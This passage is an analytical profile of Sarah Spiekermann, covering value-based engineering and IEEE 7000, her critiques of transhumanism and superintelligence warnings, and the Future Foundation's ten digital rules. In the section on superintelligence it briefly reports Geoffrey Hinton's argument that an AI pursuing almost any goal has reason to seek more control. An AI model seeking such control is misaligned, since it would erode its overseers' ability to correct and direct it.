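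The hierarchy is useful against a company that judges everything by profit or speed. It helps less when two high values compete, as knowledge and equality did at TM. Both are worth having for their own sake, and Spiekermann and Winkler compared them by the businesses they would lead to rather than by their rank. The theory also relies heavily on the value lead, whose feeling for values may differ from that of the people affected. Engineers can use most of the method without accepting Scheler's claim that values exist independently of anyone's preferences.

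### What ethical theories add to product planning

The best evidence for VBE concerns its three ethical questions. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) compared these questions with product roadmapping, in which companies plan features based on market needs and expected technical advances. The article appeared in the journal's 2024 volume. Kathrin Bednar was another doctoral student at the institute.

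The participants were 71 master's students in information systems. Twelve planned an app for bicycle couriers, 24 a smart teddy bear, and 35, working in 18 teams, a telemedicine system. All had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and then drew up a roadmap. Some weeks later, after six hours on the ethical theories, they analysed the same product using the three questions. The researchers counted an idea in the second task only if the person or team had not raised it in the first.

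| Average per participant or team | Product roadmap | New in the ethical analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Possible adverse effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas relating to a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Classes of value covered | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Originality score (0 to 1) | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The utilitarian question produced the most ideas about values, 9.3 on average, against 5.9 for virtue ethics and 2.5 for duty ethics. But the students found 44 of the 47 virtues through virtue ethics, including patience, which patients might lose if a doctor was always available online. These differences support the decision to use several theories together. The environment accounted for only 1.1 percent of the value ideas in the ethical analysis, even though the students were planning electronic toys and delivery services.

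The contrast between zero and ten adverse effects is less impressive because the ethical instructions asked for harms, while a roadmap is a list of things to build. A fairer comparison would have included a group that was asked to write down what could go wrong without being given any philosophy. The students also always did the roadmap first, so they already knew the product when they began the ethical task, which gave them three questions to answer. Excluding repeated ideas makes the count of new ones more cautious, but it probably inflates the originality score, because the obvious ideas were already in the roadmap.

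Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge the fixed order and the use of students, and they did not assess how useful the ideas were. The study therefore supports only the modest claim that structured ethical questions help people notice effects that ordinary planning leaves out. Spiekermann made a much stronger claim in the press release for the standard's launch (IEEE, 2021). She said that test users had found ten issues each, and that this showed VBE could lead to "fewer project risks and exponential innovation".

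### Published uses and their results

The main criticism of VBE is that few case studies show it producing better or more ethical systems. The uses published so far do not resolve this criticism. According to the encyclopedia article *Value-based engineering*, the City of Vienna announced in October 2024 that it would use the method to improve its web portal, mein.wien, and aimed for at least one certification. No effect on the portal or its users has been reported.

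A second Austrian project has progressed further. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, Svenja Schröder of the consultancy msg Plaut describes work for the country's largest private education provider on a new ERP system (software for managing an organisation's operations) that includes an AI assistant. Workshops based on the standard let the client raise concerns early and helped win the trust of its works council. However, this account comes from the supplier, the system was still in development, and nobody had measured whether it treated staff or trainees any better.

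In 2025, the FEASTS project used VBE outside computing, for an ethical assessment of cultured meat and seafood. The researchers were examining the technology's opportunities and risks, and the published description includes no measured outcome. The chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform told Spiekermann that VBE would change "80–85%" of how one designs a system and that he would use it again. He was describing the design process rather than its results for users.

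Spiekermann replies that ethical success cannot be measured precisely. Nobody can count the breaches that a careful design prevented, and people differ in whether they notice a value. She and Winkler suggest collecting users' experiences and judging engineers by their documented effort, such as how many core values they address. But a company can document every step and still release a harmful product. The Metro Group had already used a privacy assessment to justify leaving its RFID tags active.

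Her method also allows more measurement than this reply suggests. If every requirement has a threshold, a company can test whether it has met each one. TM could have counted how many uninsured patients got an appointment with a recommended specialist and compared that number with an ordinary referral service's. Such results would show whether a system delivered what its makers had promised, though they would not prove that the system is good.

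### Standardisation, certification and uptake

ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in November 2022, under a fast-track procedure, as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. In March 2023 Spiekermann published *Value-Based Engineering*, a guide with forms for project teams and her interpretation of the standard. Value-based engineering also has ten principles that supplement the standard, including a willingness to abandon a product on ethical grounds.

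In July 2024 Austrian Standards, the national standards body, began to certify individuals as VBE "ambassadors", combining IEEE 7000 with parts of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. The certificate confirms a person's competence, not the quality of the systems they work on. In 2025 IEEE and Austrian Standards were among the winners of the Digital Humanism Award for their work with VBE. *Value-based engineering* does not name Spiekermann as a winner.

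Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann (2025) collected reflections on the standard's origins and early adoption. The standard still has few known users. The organisations listed in the encyclopedia article in March 2026 were still mostly Austrian, though companies may use the method without announcing it. Outside Austria, the European Defence Agency has recommended VBE for designing defence systems that use AI, and in the United States, Purdue University's *Value-based Engineering (VBE)* presents VBE as a partner of the university. Anyone can read the standard for free, and IEEE is not currently revising it.

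## Public positions on AI and present roles, 2017 to 2026

While the P7000 working group was drafting its standard, Spiekermann also began to dispute the view of human beings that she saw behind much new technology. In *Wider den Transhumanismus* ("Against transhumanism"), published in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, Franck, Spiekermann and colleagues (2017) attacked the movement that wants to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. They warned that genetic, nano- and neurotechnology were giving humanity the means to direct its own evolution. Echoing the first line of the *Communist Manifesto*, they wrote of a spectre whose "priests and augurs" had already occupied laboratories, universities, companies and political institutions. As Singer (2020) summarises their objection, transhumanists see a person only as something for science to improve.

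In *Vorsicht vor dem Mensch 2.0* ("Beware of human 2.0"), published in Harvard Business Manager, Spiekermann put the point in economic terms. She argued that prosperity for all depends on a benevolent view of people, and asked whether that view would survive if transhumanism spread among elites. Her argument rests on the assumption that wanting to improve people means thinking badly of them, but a transhumanist can reply that doctors improve bodies without contempt for their patients. Several of her later allies work on robotic and neural aids, so she seems to object to the picture of humans as defective machines rather than to implants.

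She set out her own alternative in *Digitale Ethik* (2019), a book for general readers whose subtitle means "a value system for the 21st century". She argues that a product is not progress just because it is new or more efficient, and that people should judge digital technology by the values it strengthens or damages. The book extends VBE's approach from a single product to society. A project team can rank the values for one service and sign the ranking, but a society that disagrees about values needs some other way to decide.

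### A manifesto for binding law

In 2021 Spiekermann put her name to a call for legislation. The Transatlantic Reflection Group's *A Manifesto in Defense of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2021) lists her among 13 contributors, including the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Nemitz (2021), an adviser at the European Commission, recalls in *Democracy through law* that he and Konstantinos Karachalios, IEEE's director of standardisation, had the idea for the initiative in late 2020. From March 2021 the group met online for two hours on the last Friday of each month. Nemitz wrote the first draft and Schaake the second, and the other members proposed detailed changes.

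The manifesto, dated 14 June 2021 to coincide with President Biden's visit to Brussels, argues that a few technology companies have gained so much economic power that elected governments can no longer hold them to account. Its 17 demands include stricter merger control, access for regulators to companies' algorithms and databases, and a treaty on autonomous weapons. The twelfth demand, the closest to Spiekermann's own work, is that AI systems should protect human dignity, democracy and other values by design, throughout their life cycle.

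For a decade she had worked mainly on procedures that companies could adopt or ignore, and she had seen the Metro Group use one of them to justify leaving its RFID tags active. The manifesto calls for laws that the state enforces, with heavier duties for the largest companies. It still leaves room for standards such as IEEE 7000, because it proposes that legislators set the principles in language free of technical buzzwords and leave the details to regulators and standards bodies. The EU instead passed a law specifically about AI in 2024. In a 2025 interview, Schlaffer's *KI fehlt beides* ("AI lacks both"), Spiekermann objected that 85 percent of systems escape the law's planned certification and that Europe lacks the experts to check the rest.

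### Warnings of superintelligence

After ChatGPT appeared, her public statements turned to what AI can and cannot do. In Kuchenbecker's *Es geht jetzt fundamental darum, jemand zu sein!* (2023) ("What matters now is to be somebody"), she called ChatGPT a "stochastic parrot", although she found it impressive and illustrated her lectures with an image generator. In a January 2024 talk at DLD, a technology conference in Munich, she questioned the story that AI will surpass and replace humans, according to DLD's speaker page. She made the case at greatest length in profil's *… dann sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025) ("... then we are at the machines' mercy"), an interview with the Austrian news magazine on 2 August 2025.

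She said there that nobody who warns of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, had explained what in their data pointed to it. She named the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk. In her view, some of those who warn of it want money or attention, and all of them, Hinton included, rely on a contested theory from cognitive science that the brain works like a neural network, which makes it easy to suppose a machine could do the same. She said the talk of superintelligence distracts the public from faulty software, security problems and the cost of IT.

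Since leaving Google in 2023 to speak freely, Hinton has argued that many copies of a digital system can pool what each learns, which human brains cannot do, and that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to seek more control. His case does not depend on secret data. Spiekermann replied to such warnings that hardly any of the computer scientists she talks to believe dead matter could become independent and gain a consciousness of its own. Her reply treats independence and consciousness as one step, although Hinton's argument requires only independence.

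Her claim about distraction is harder to judge. She offered no evidence that people who worry about superintelligence care less about present harms, and Hinton also warned of fake images and lost jobs when he left Google. But politicians have limited time, and the faults she lists already cost companies money.

### Association, thinking and consciousness

Spiekermann told profil that language models can only associate, stringing words together according to probabilities learned from everything humanity has written. She compared them to a student who knows little but talks fluently in an exam. An examiner can see through the student, but users are so impressed by the machine's fluency that they take it for a living mind. She also borrowed Marshall McLuhan's image of driving by the rear-view mirror to argue that AI works from the past, while people have an intuition for what will matter next.

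Hinton had answered this objection in 2023 on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. He accepted that the models predict the next word, but said that doing this well requires understanding the sentences before it. In his view, developers train a model to predict, but the resulting mechanism need not be simple.

Spiekermann granted that AI may notice connections everyone has missed, but said that scientists must then investigate them and that only humans can do this. Her only support for this was her view that the models merely associate. That describes how they work, but whether they can investigate something depends on the results they produce.

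Spiekermann said that the mass of data can bury the truth. Her example was that a chatbot will repeat the textbook account of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments unless the user already knows the criticism. That is a weakness, but a person who has read only the textbook makes the same mistake, so the example does not show a difference between machines and people.

Whether a machine is conscious is a separate question from what it can do, since a proof can be correct whether or not its author experiences anything. Spiekermann rules out consciousness in machines on the grounds that life, thought and understanding are far more complex than a neural network and that science can so far only speculate about them. If science can only speculate, it can hardly rule out machine consciousness either. Hinton said in a radio interview in January 2025 that he thought AI was already conscious. He asked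 listeners to imagine replacing one brain cell with a device that behaves identically, and then the next, and argued that consciousness would not vanish along the way. The thought experiment is a good reply to the claim that dead matter can never be conscious, but it concerns a copy of a brain, which a language model is not.

### Students, and the price of doing it properly

Spiekermann used the word "apocalyptic" only about education. She told profil that 39 of 40 students in a recent round of oral exams could not answer a simple question. They had prepared with AI, although she had expressly forbidden it, and were surprised by what she asked about the textbook. She fears that students who let AI think for them develop neither memory nor a language of their own, and that a democracy loses its independent citizens as a result. Some colleagues would teach students to write better prompts,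 but she argues that asking a good question takes a great deal of knowledge, so pupils should learn material by heart from their first year at school until they leave university. She also told Schlaffer that the law should ban smartphones and social media for children.

The exam result is alarming but does not support such a broad conclusion. Spiekermann had no comparable group from before ChatGPT and admitted that she could not prove the students had used AI. But more capable AI would not resolve her worry, since a machine's ability to do research does not show that students learn from using it. More capable AI may even make the problem worse by giving students less reason to struggle with a task themselves.

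She also told profil that companies avoid value-based engineering because they want to cut costs and move fast. She said they buy cheap software and hire consultants, who can justify a fee of €500,000 only by promising to save the client at least a million. Companies then use AI to save money when they could use it to improve employees' work. Her explanation fits the case of the Viennese telemedicine start-up, whose chief executive set aside the ethical analysis in favour of his business plan. However, companies also have a sounder reason to hesitate, because nobody has yet published measurements showing that value-based engineering produces better systems.

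### The Future Foundation and its ten rules

In the same interview, Spiekermann announced a forum for the problems she thought the superintelligence debate was obscuring. This forum, the Future Foundation, presented itself in Vienna on 29 September 2025. Its press release, *10 Regeln für die Digitale Welt* (2025), describes 16 scholars and authors from three countries who reject the idea that digital transformation is inevitable and want to limit it for the sake of human dignity and democracy. The release names only 15 of them, while 17 people signed the full text of the rules at Göttweig Abbey in Austria in April 2025. The foundation's members include Nemitz, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and the legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst.

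Spiekermann is the corresponding author of *The Power of 10* (Spiekermann-Hoff, Langheinrich and colleagues, 2026), the group's English account of its eight months of work. Twelve experts first described the problems they saw in their own fields. Three members, advised by an Old Testament scholar, then prepared a guide to the wider meaning of the biblical Ten Commandments, which the group used to draft the rules. Members disagreed about religion, so each was free to present the result as biblical or to base it on human rights alone.

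| Rule, in short | Commandment behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology is not an end in itself | No other gods | Do not try to digitise everything |
| 2. Machines are not human | Do not misuse God's name | Chatbots should not simulate an "I" |
| 3. Make room for leisure and meeting in person | Keep the Sabbath | Design systems with time offline |
| 4. Preserve social and democratic skills | Honour father and mother | Support civil communities |
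| 5. Do not destroy nature for technical progress | Do not kill | Use AI as a scarce resource |
| 6. People are not mere data objects | Do not commit adultery | Put the person before the score |
| 7. Protect human potential | Do not steal | Let a human make the first creative proposal |
| 8. Do not deny the limits of technology | Do not bear false witness | Admit machine errors and pursue them |
| 9. Do not use machines to undermine others' freedom | Do not covet your neighbour's wife | Think twice before tracking a child or partner |
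| 10. Prevent concentrated power and ensure participation | Do not covet your neighbour's goods | Prefer open and interoperable systems |

Spiekermann had criticised lists of values in 2021 because they distract engineers from what matters in a particular product. Spiekermann-Hoff and colleagues answer that their list has a different purpose, which is to give individuals a sense of direction in daily life. It is short enough to memorise and leaves each person to interpret it. The distinction is fair, but the list does not help people when two rules conflict, for example when an AI system that uses a lot of energy would let a disabled person take part in public life.

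Her own early research suggests a more serious difficulty, which is that users may learn the rules by heart and still not be protected by them when it matters. In the Berlin shopping experiment, people who cared strongly about privacy still told a friendly bot almost everything. The rules probably have a better chance of working with designers, who make their choices in advance and for everyone. Some of the aims require a government, such as the break-up of technology monopolies that Aszmann, Coenen and colleagues (2025) call for in the German commentary on rule 10 in *10 Regeln für die Digitale Welt*.

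The rules also reflect her view of AI. Under rule 1, The Power of 10 treats talk of superintelligence as a sign that engineers have fallen in love with their creations. Rule 8 warns against overestimating technology, but no rule addresses underestimating it, which could leave people just as badly prepared.

### Cathedrals and classrooms

By March 2026 Spiekermann sounded more hopeful about AI's potential. Her article *Kathedralen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* ("Cathedrals of artificial intelligence") appeared in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Digitaler Humanismus für eine techno-öko-soziale Transformation der Weltgesellschaft* (2026). In it she compares AI to fire, calls it a high point in the history of technology and expects that it could bring a boom in scientific knowledge. She also notes that people can delegate tasks such as programming to AI. This is hard to reconcile with her claim in profil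 that only humans can follow up what AI discovers, since in many fields much of that work is writing and running programs. She still maintains that a chatbot "calculates" and does not "think".

She argues that Europe could build AI as ambitiously as it once built Gothic cathedrals, which she says required values, building craft and a shared ethos. In her view, today's AI companies have only weak values, because "don't be evil" is a much lower aim than making people wiser, and they really build for profit. The craft exists in VBE, but companies assemble software from components they cannot inspect, leaving nobody responsible for the whole. The ten rules are meant to supply the ethos that she thinks the Ten Commandments gave medieval masons.

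She concedes that her picture of the Middle Ages is idealised, and she infers the masons' honesty from the fact that they finished the buildings. Some of her modern evidence is also loose. She writes that VBE uncovers ten times as many risks as ordinary planning, citing her study with Bednar. That study gives no such ratio, because the product roadmap did not ask the students for adverse effects and they listed none. She also argues that a company which replaces people with AI only exchanges human errors for software errors, leaving the total unchanged, but she does not compare the two error rates.

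The article is most useful where she describes what better AI would do. Because messages now reach people everywhere and at any time, she proposes a software agent, controlled by the user, that decides who may reach the user, when and where. A car, like the talking one in the television series *Knight Rider*, could protect its driver without reporting to the manufacturer or overruling the driver. A team could turn these design goals into requirements and test them.

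In 2026 she presented the rules to other audiences, speaking at DLD (2026) on "Rules for True Progress Versus Idolatry" and, on 18 March, at a conference on digital education in Vienna. In the slides for the Vienna talk, *10 Regeln für die Digitale Welt*, Spiekermann (2026) applies rule 10 to Austrian schools, where she puts Microsoft's share of educational software at 60 to 80 percent and Google's at 10 to 30 percent. Both companies' products handle pupils' marks, homework and messages. She also estimates that between a quarter and half of parents track their children by GPS at least occasionally.

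She also told the teachers that IT uses up 41 percent of a person's carbon budget. That budget is the small amount of emissions compatible with 1.5 degrees of warming, so the figure does not mean that IT causes 41 percent of present emissions. She had blurred this distinction in the interview with Schlaffer, where she described a "CO2 cake" whose slices for IT, transport, meat and everything else added up to 100 percent.

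### Present roles

Spiekermann still holds the chair she took in 2009. In September 2025, WU Vienna listed her as the only professor for the Institute for Information Systems and Society who may supervise doctorates. According to her author's note in FIfF-Kommunikation from March 2026, she heads the institute.

In March 2026, WU Vienna's research profile listed four of Spiekermann's projects with no end date. She leads the newest, which began in December 2025, with Marta Sabou and A. Kagan as researchers. Another, which began in January 2023, also includes Ali Hessami, who chaired the P7000 working group, and Yvonne Hofstetter, an entrepreneur and author. Spiekermann and Hofstetter are both members of the Future Foundation.

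Other titles in her biographies refer to past roles. Her 2025 European Forum Alpbach biography lists her as vice-chair of the P7000 group from 2016 to 2021, and that work ended once IEEE had approved the standard. The note on her in profil mentions that she has advised the European Commission and the OECD, but lists no current appointment. The list of signatories that Nemitz printed with the manifesto describes her as a managing partner at the consultancy PwC, but she almost certainly never held that title. The next signatory's name had probably dropped out of the list. Her biographies from 2025 and 2026 mention no current seat on a company board or government advisory body.
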